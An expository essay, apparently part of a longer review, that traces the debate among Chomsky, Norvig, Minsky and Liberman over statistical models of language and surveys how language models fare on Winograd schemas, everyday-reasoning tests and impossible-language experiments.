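Liberman's post also quoted a 2005 speech by the computational linguist Martin Kay that gets closer to the real disagreement. Kay said that the ambiguities left after a program has analysed a sentence's grammar are questions about the world. Statistical systems resolve them by counting which words occur near each other, and the counts substitute for knowledge the systems don't have. He called this an "ignorance model" and thought it "pathetically inadequate" for the purpose, though perhaps the best available for now.

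In 2000, Minsky considered whether counting words could ever amount to knowing about the world. He imagined an entrepreneur who proposes to gather common sense from the whole web, and objected that much common sense has never been written down because it seems too obvious to mention. He also thought that a machine can't learn something until it has a suitable way to represent it. He conceded that a simple system might in principle evolve its own representations, but only over great spans of time. Researchers have since tested these predictions.

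### Winograd schemas

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test that seemed to require common sense. Its best-known item is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Here "it" refers to the trophy, but if "large" is replaced with "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. People see this at once because they know how objects fit into containers. Levesque called such pairs of sentences Winograd schemas, after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis had a similar example. Because changing one word reverses the answer, a crude rule such as "choose the nearest noun" is right exactly half the time.

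Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, collected the scores:

| Who or what took the test | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, on 143 of the schemas | 92.1% |
| Best entry in the 2016 contest, on 60 similar pronoun questions | 58% |
| Language model with extra training on pronoun questions, May 2019 | 72.5% |
| Larger language model with more such training, November 2019 | 90.1% |
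| GPT-3, without such training, 2020 | 88.3% |

Most of the other entrants in 2016 had hand-written only the knowledge that the published examples needed, and their programs did no better than chance on new questions. In a later experiment, one reasoning program solved 84.2% of the schemas when people analysed the sentences and supplied the background knowledge, but fewer than half when software analysed the sentences instead. The reasoning worked well enough but depended on people to prepare the material, whereas language models learned from text without that help.

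This result counts against Minsky's doubts about the web. But Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the test's developers, don't think it shows common sense. They concluded that they had been wrong to assume a machine would need common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Some items were also easier than intended, because word associations reveal the answer in 37 of the 273 standard sentences. For example, roofs are repaired more often than trees. The schemas had also been on the web for years, so they, or discussions of them, could have been in the models' training data.

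Leakage of this kind can't fully explain high scores or later failures. *WinoWhat* (2025) reworded questions from WinoGrande, a much larger set modelled on the schemas, and every model did worse on the new wording. The drop also appeared on questions that were not in the training data, so memorisation alone doesn't account for it. The models were relying partly on how a question was phrased, a weakness that is harder to remove than leakage.

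Other tests have similar problems. Tang (2026) wrote in *BrainBench* that the best language models are near human level on most of the older commonsense tests. But *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, described an audit of one of them, HellaSwag, in which models choose a sensible continuation of a passage. Some of the choices were ungrammatical, and models often picked the same answer even when the auditors gave them irrelevant text to continue, so a high score on such a test is weak evidence for or against a model having common sense.

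### Everyday reasoning in 2026

Minsky's description of AI as a field that does hard things before easy ones is still partly accurate. *BabyVision* (2026) compares models with children aged 3 to 12 on visual skills that people develop before they can talk. It reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.8% on an expert-level test that combines images with specialist knowledge. It also cites several studies, mostly from 2024, in which models did poorly on basic perception. This supports his point that much of what children know is not in text.

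Reasoning shows a similar gap. A child who is told she can have ice cream if she tidies her room will conclude that she gets none if she doesn't. That doesn't follow in formal logic, but it is what the speaker meant. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) found that models trained to reason at length were nearly perfect where everyday reasoning agrees with formal logic and much worse where the two differ. Minsky called for several ways to think, and a sense of which one suits the occasion, to address this kind of rigidity.

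In the most familiar failure of 2026, a model is asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to wash a car. The car needs to be there, but many models recommend walking. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) tested seven models, and six preferred walking in every version of the question. The experiment also varied the distance and compared the answers with those for a trip to a coffee shop. Mentioning the car wash made every model somewhat more inclined to drive, but the answer still depended on the distance, which is irrelevant to a person who understands the errand. The models treated the need to bring the car as one small factor among many, like a fibre in the mattress of Minsky's bed, when it was essential, like one of the legs.

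Tang's test has 100 such questions, for example whether to look up troubleshooting steps online when your internet connection is down. Claude Opus 4.6 got 80.3% right and GPT-4o, a much older model, got 39.7%. Tang had no formal human baseline, although most adults would presumably find the questions easy. All eight models got the same three questions wrong on every attempt.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, investigated whether models lack the relevant knowledge or fail to use it. They wrote 1,145 requests that are impossible for an everyday reason, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and included numbers that could prompt a model to calculate an answer. The best of twelve models, Claude Opus 4.7, spotted the problem and declined to go along with the request 54.8% of the time. Eight scored below 30%. These figures exaggerate how often models fail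 in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues kept the questions that a strong model got wrong. The best models in the test date from April 2026, so the scores may already be outdated.

A follow-up test by Wu and colleagues is more informative. They took cases in which four of the models had noticed the problem but gone along with the request anyway. When they pointed out the problem, or asked about the fact without the surrounding task, each model corrected itself more than 90% of the time. So the models generally had the knowledge, and had acquired it without anyone typing in 50 million items. This is the strongest evidence against Minsky's view that machines could not get most of their common sense from the written record.

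The same experiment fits the other half of his theory better. One model, GLM-5.1, identified the problem but still complied on 44% of all the questions. In his terms, the critic had worked and the selector had not. But these failures don't show that a machine needs his architecture to avoid them, since changing the instructions can help a lot. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times, and it was wrong every time. Giving it details about the car and where it was parked raised the score to 30%. Making it spell out the situation and the task before answering raised the score to 85%.

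Wu and colleagues also tried three instructions on two models, and all three helped. Telling the model to check first whether the task was possible helped most. Requiring a written verdict before it went on helped least, perhaps because the models sometimes produced a perfunctory verdict and then did not follow it. Longer reasoning does not always help. In Tang's test it added about three points overall but lowered GPT-5.4's score on everyday physics by 27 points, although that category had only five questions, each worth 20 points.

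## Chomsky's objection to statistical models and Norvig's reply

### Pinker's question

Pinker put his last question of the evening to both Chomsky and Minsky. He said that AI and cognitive science were making much more use of probabilistic information that a learner gathers from enormous amounts of experience, whereas probabilities had played no big role in the classic work, including the models of generative grammar. InfiniteMIT shows that he began to ask whether this account of the field was right, lost track of his sentence and invited Chomsky to finish it.

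Chomsky replied that statistical models of language had produced some successes and a lot of failures. The successes he knew of combined statistics with universal grammar. His example was how a child finds the words in running speech. In 1955 he had assumed that transitional probabilities, the chances of one sound following another, would be enough to find them. After "eleph", the rest of "elephant" is nearly certain, but after "elephant" almost anything can follow. A learner could therefore put a word boundary wherever the next sound becomes hard to predict.

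This turned out to be wrong. Charles Yang, a former MIT student, showed that in English the method mostly finds syllables. It does much better if the learner also assumes that each word has one main stress, and better still with information about the pitch and stress of whole phrases. The example is good evidence for combining statistics with structure, but weaker evidence that the structure is inborn, since a child might learn the stress pattern from hearing a few words spoken in isolation.

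Chomsky then turned to statistical work that ignores the structure of language. He said it succeeds only in an odd sense that "interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data", and that he knew of nothing like it in the history of science. He compared this work to a statistical study of bees. Bee scientists do intricate experiments, such as having bees fly to an island to see whether they leave an odour trail. Someone could instead videotape bees swarming, analyse the tapes statistically and predict the next swarm better than the scientists can, but Chomsky said the scientists wouldn't care because they aren't trying to predict swarms.

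Chomsky said physicists could likewise study videotapes of the view from his office window instead of balls rolling down frictionless planes. MIT's transcript has "bees flying" past the window, but Language Log's *Keynote Panel* has "leaves flying". "Leaves" is more likely, because he had used falling leaves to make the same point in a lecture seven months earlier.

Technology Review changed the example. In the passage that Language Log quoted, the researchers simulate the dance of a bee returning to the hive without trying to understand why it dances. Chomsky was complaining that researchers treated prediction as the goal, but this version suggests that he was complaining about a neglect of meaning, because a bee's dance tells other bees where to find food.

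### Norvig's five answers

Norvig replied before the end of May 2011. *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* attributes five claims to Chomsky and answers each:

| Claim Norvig attributes to Chomsky | Norvig's answer |
|---|---|
| Engineering success is irrelevant to science. | It is not the only measure of science, but it is evidence, though not proof, that a model has something right. |
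| Describing language accurately is butterfly collecting, and only principles matter. | Science needs facts and theories, and most of its history is the laborious gathering of facts. |
| Statistical models are incomprehensible and give no insight. | Nobody can understand billions of numbers one by one, but people can study where a model fails and how it learns. |
| People turn a meaning into a sentence structure and then into words, without using probabilities. | A listener must work out what a speaker most likely meant from a noisy signal, which is a problem of probability. |
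| Statistical models provably can't learn language, so language must be innate. | The proof, from 1967, has nothing to do with the task children face. People have some inborn ability, but it may not be specific to language and may itself use statistics. |

Norvig has since revised *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. In a copy printed in January 2019, he called Chomsky "wrong to push the needle so far towards theory over facts" and said it was "much more likely" than not that people learn language by something like statistical inference. The current version drops the first remark and says only that the inborn ability to learn language "certainly could" work that way. He also strengthened his claim about engineering, where he now calls the position of statistical models "overwhelmingly dominant" instead of "dominant".

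### Accuracy and insight

Norvig's letter counts were more accurate than the spelling rule but gave little insight. His accuracy figures for the rule come from a short calculation. The probability that a word in his sample contains "ie" is 0.0177, and for "ei" it is 0.0046. "I before E" on its own is therefore right in this proportion of cases:

0.0177 / (0.0177 + 0.0046) = 0.793

With "except after C" added, the rule is right about "cei" (0.0005) and about "ie" after any other letter (0.0163). It is wrong about "cie" (0.0014) and about "ei" after any other letter (0.0041):

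(0.0005 + 0.0163) / (0.0005 + 0.0163 + 0.0014 + 0.0041) = 0.753

The 0.163 in Norvig's table is a misprint for 0.0163, since the two "ie" figures have to add up to 0.0177 and his own calculation uses the correct number.

Norvig's second example is the US Supreme Court, where every justice present shakes hands with every other when the Court convenes. The formula n(n − 1)/2 gives the number of handshakes among n justices, but a table of the answers for zero to nine justices describes the same facts. Norvig says that a preference for the formula has to rest on something other than the theory itself. He then concedes that the formula is more useful if Congress adds a justice, because it gives the answer for ten justices, 45, and the table stops at nine.

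That concession helps Chomsky, because people value an explanation partly for covering cases nobody has recorded. But the concession also suggests that a fair test of statistical models is whether they can do more than repeat their data.

### New sentences

Chomsky had argued since the 1950s that they could not. One of his arguments, as Norvig presents it, uses sentences like these, where the asterisk marks an ungrammatical one:

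- She never, ever, ever, ever fiddles around with electrical equipment.
- \* She never, ever, ever, ever fiddle around with electrical equipment.

The verb has to agree with "she", however many times the speaker says "ever". Shannon's models were Markov chains, which predict each word from a fixed number of words before it. A chain that looks back two words predicts the verb from "ever, ever" alone, whether the sentence began with "she" or "I". A chain that looks back further still fails on long enough sentences, because the speaker can always add another "ever".

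Norvig agreed that this rules out Markov chains as a model of English, but it does not rule out probabilistic models in general. A probabilistic model can have an internal state that records "the subject is *she*" and stays the same through any number of "evers". Other sentences, with phrases nested inside phrases, need more than that, and a probabilistic context-free grammar can handle many of them. Such a grammar gives a probability to each rule for building phrases out of smaller phrases, and the probability of a sentence structure is the product of the probabilities of the rules used to build it.

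Norvig also argued more generally that any model that gives fixed answers is a probabilistic model in which every probability is 0 or 1. Probabilistic models can therefore do everything that fixed ones can, he reasoned, so a valid objection to them as a class would have to be that they can do too much. Chomsky later made an objection of this kind.

The other famous example comes from Chomsky's 1956 paper. In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), he wrote that no English speaker had ever encountered "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" or the same words in reverse order, yet only the first is grammatical. Fernando Pereira tested this in 2001 with a statistical model that sorted words into categories and learned from newspaper text. The model gave the first sentence 200,000 times the probability of the second. Norvig worried that Chomsky's sentence might have appeared in the newspapers, so he trained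 a much cruder model, without categories, on books published from 1800 to 1954. It still gave the first sentence about 10,000 times the probability of the second.

These results refute the idea that a statistical model must treat all new sentences alike. Pereira's result is more persuasive because his model had categories that could capture a pattern such as adjective, noun, verb, adverb. Norvig's cruder model may have benefited from familiar word pairs, since he had found "colorless green", "green ideas" and "ideas sleep" in print before 1955.

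Neither result shows that probability and grammaticality are the same thing. Norvig pointed out that both sentences are extremely improbable compared with "Effective green products sell well", and he considered this an advantage over a grammar that can only accept or reject sentences. It does help in predicting what people say. But a low probability isn't enough to determine whether a sentence is ungrammatical or merely strange, and Chomsky wanted a theory of that difference.

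Norvig doubted that the difference between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences is always sharp. Dictionaries list "quake" as a verb that takes no object, yet someone has written "It quaked her bowels." Linguists who use a grammar of fixed rules must either dismiss the sentence as an error or change the rule and let in many sentences that should stay ungrammatical. A probabilistic grammar can give this use of "quake" a low probability.

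### Two cultures, and how bee science works

Norvig thought the real disagreement was one the statistician Leo Breiman had described in 2001. Statisticians in what Breiman called the data modelling culture assume that nature follows a fairly simple formula and use data to estimate the numbers in it. Those in the algorithmic modelling culture look for any procedure, however complicated, that predicts new data well, and don't expect it to resemble the process that produced the data. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the first group but preferred the second. He worried that if the simple formula is wrong, the conclusions describe the formula rather than nature.

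Chomsky's objection fits the algorithmic culture better than it fits statistics as a whole. But Norvig's evidence that scientists have always valued prediction is poor. He went through the titles and abstracts in then-current issues of *Science* and *Cell*, along with the 2010 Nobel Prizes in science, and judged that every one was more about "accurately modeling the world" than about insight, though he warned readers that he might be biased. A larger problem is that Chomsky was objecting to "approximating unanalyzed data", such as a videotape of a swarm. The abstract Norvig quoted instead reports a planned experiment on the efficiency of a newly designed light-emitting device.

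The linguist Mark Liberman gave a better reply in *Straw men and Bee Science*, published on Language Log on 4 June 2011. He separated two arguments that Chomsky had combined: that science should aim at explanation, and that it should proceed by contrived experiments far removed from natural conditions. Liberman mostly accepted the first and showed that the second is wrong about bees.

Karl von Frisch, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on bee communication, distrusted elaborate apparatus. He had begun studying bees because a distinguished scientist had concluded in a laboratory that they were colour-blind, which made no sense to anyone who had watched them among flowers. His student Martin Lindauer recorded how one bee spent each day of its 25-day life. Even in a 2005 radar study, scientists could track only 17 of the recruits heading for food, and they had to glue a transponder to each one.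 Liberman thought that bee scientists would be delighted to have millions of such tracks. But they collected observations in order to explain them, so Liberman's history supports Chomsky's view of the aim of science and refutes his view of its methods.

Kevin Gold, a computer scientist, criticised both men in Reactor's *Norvig vs. Chomsky and the Fight for the Future of AI* (2011). He compared Chomsky's theory, which kept acquiring parameters to cover exceptions, to astronomy just before Copernicus, and Google's approach to looking up the answers to maths homework. A modern algorithm, he wrote, could predict the motions of the planets without discovering Kepler's laws. He wondered whether successful prediction needs human understanding, but suspected that simple theories would win in the end.

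### Was Norvig fair to Chomsky?

Liberman, who had studied under Chomsky, called Norvig's reading of Chomsky "mostly accurate". That seems right about Chomsky's general outlook, but less so about what he said on the panel. Norvig's essay quotes the transcript as if "a lot of failures" led straight to the "notion of success", leaving out the whole discussion of word boundaries without marking the gap. In the omitted passage, Chomsky endorsed a statistical method, provided it had some linguistic structure to work with. Norvig's claim that Chomsky "dismisses all probabilistic models" is therefore too strong.

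The fifth claim is the least fair, because Chomsky did not tell the panel that anyone had proved statistical learning impossible. Liberman later argued, in Language Log's *The Forever War*, that Chomsky isn't even committed to the view that the genes encode grammar in detail. On Liberman's reading, Chomsky thinks the parts of language that interest him follow from the logic of the situation, perhaps with the help of one small mutation.

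Norvig also compared Chomsky to Bill O'Reilly, a television presenter who had said that nobody could explain the tides. Norvig's point was that both men demand a deeper "why" than science can give. The comparison is a good joke but a poor argument, because a short law of gravity that accounts for the tides is the sort of explanation Chomsky admires. Within days, a reader of Language Log noticed that Norvig had softened one jibe from "a Mystic" to "perhaps a bit of a Mystic".

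Chomsky clarified his position the following year in an interview with Katz (2012), *Noam Chomsky on Where Artificial Intelligence Went Wrong*. "There's nothing wrong with probability theory," he said, or with statistics. He wanted to know what people were using them for. You could forecast tomorrow's weather by assuming it will resemble yesterday's in Cleveland and correcting the guess as results come in, but meteorologists want to know how weather works. Similarly, he argued, getting closer and closer to matching the archives of The Wall Street Journal would teach you nothing about language. He also conceded that the approach was not totally new, since there had been "things like it in the past".

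Katz offered Chomsky a compromise, in which the mind has rich inborn structures and probability connects them to noisy data. Chomsky did not fully accept it. He said that an infant picks language out of the surrounding noise by looking for particular things, and that an ape could do roughly the same statistics without learning language.

Chomsky's best example was "Instinctively, eagles that fly swim." Listeners connect "instinctively" with "swim", although "fly" is nearer and makes more sense, because they follow the sentence's structure rather than counting words. He added that people in experiments could work out counting rules in invented languages, such as making a sentence negative by changing its third word. But the brain's usual language areas apparently did not become active, as if the task were a puzzle. He said that more evidence would be welcome.

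### How Minsky might have answered

Minsky's earlier statements allow a reasonable guess at what he would have said if Pinker had had more time. Minsky (2008) called statistics "the dominant thing right now" and said that summarising experience as probabilities is great "except if something new happens". He wanted a machine to use logic, neural networks and statistics at different times. In a 2003 talk in The Understanding Group's *Marvin Minsky at TEDMED3*, he said there was "nothing wrong with neural networks", which could solve some kinds of problems but not others.

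Minsky would probably have agreed with Chomsky that statistics is not enough. His former student Mike Travers wrote in a message to Language Log that both men saw statistics as at most a means by which the mind derives structure from experience.

But Minsky would also have disagreed with Chomsky, whose models of good science were Galileo and physics. He would have thought it another mistake to search for a few elegant principles of mind. In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, Minsky (1990) blamed the split between symbolic AI and neural networks on researchers in both camps who wanted to explain intelligence with as few assumptions as physicists use. He thought they should learn from biology, because the brain consists of thousands of specialised parts that evolved over hundreds of millions of years.

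Some of Minsky's reasons have held up better than others. The objection about new events applies to a table of past cases, but Pereira's model had already handled a sentence that was not in its training data. In 1990 Minsky also doubted that neural networks could in general analyse the nested phrases of natural language without additional architecture. Today's language models are neural networks and handle such phrases routinely, though their designs have far more structure than the networks he was criticising. His complaint that nothing outside a network can access the knowledge in its numbers still describes a real difficulty, and is close to the third claim that Norvig attributed to Chomsky.

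### Language models and impossible languages

Chomsky returned to the subject in March 2023, when he, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull published *The False Promise of ChatGPT* in The New York Times. They distinguished predicting that an apple will fall if you open your hand from explaining why any such object would fall, and so what could not happen. They argued that programs like ChatGPT can't make this distinction, and that they learn languages humans could never acquire as easily as they learn real ones. Norvig's general argument had left open this objection that statistical models can do too much.

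Steven Piantadosi, a cognitive scientist, replied the same month in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*. He argued that the models had learned grammar from text without an inborn universal grammar, which many linguists had thought impossible, and that researchers should therefore treat them as serious theories of language. But large models are trained on far more text than any child hears, so their success shows that some learner can do without universal grammar but does not establish whether a child can.

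The claim about impossible languages was easier to test. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Julie Kallini and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch on about 100 million words of English, an amount closer to what a child hears while growing up. They also trained models on altered versions of the same text. Some versions shuffled or reversed the words of each sentence, and others used a counting rule unlike anything in a known human language. In "He cleans his very messy bookshelf", for example, the rule moved the marker for the verb ending four words past the verb, to the end of the sentence.

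The models learned ordinary English more efficiently than the altered versions, contrary to what Chomsky and his co-authors had said. The difference was greatest for random shuffling, which leaves very little to learn, and much smaller for the counting rules, which are the interesting case. Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that a proper test of Chomsky's claim would compare a rule that counts words with one that depends on phrase structure. In the experiment's version with normal grammar, the marker came directly after the verb, so a model could succeed by learning that the two were adjacent.

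Studies of more languages have given mixed results. Xiulin Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, trained small models on 12 languages from four families. The models largely distinguished real languages from impossible versions of them, but Yang and colleagues concluded that the models' preferences were weaker than people's. Imry Ziv and colleagues (2025) applied the same general method to a wider set of languages and alterations, and found that the model usually learned the impossible version just as easily as the real one. Their result supports Chomsky, at least for models of this size and design.

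These experiments use statistical models in a way that neither man described in 2011. The researchers changed one feature of a language at a time and measured what became harder for a model to learn, rather than treating accurate text prediction as the goal. A bee scientist might similarly move a hive to an island. Norvig had suggested that people could gain insight by studying how a model learns, and Chomsky prefers science that uses contrived experiments like these. There is no comparable measurement for people, because nobody can raise a child on a language with counting rules. It is therefore hard to say how strong a model's preference for real languages would have to be to match a human one.
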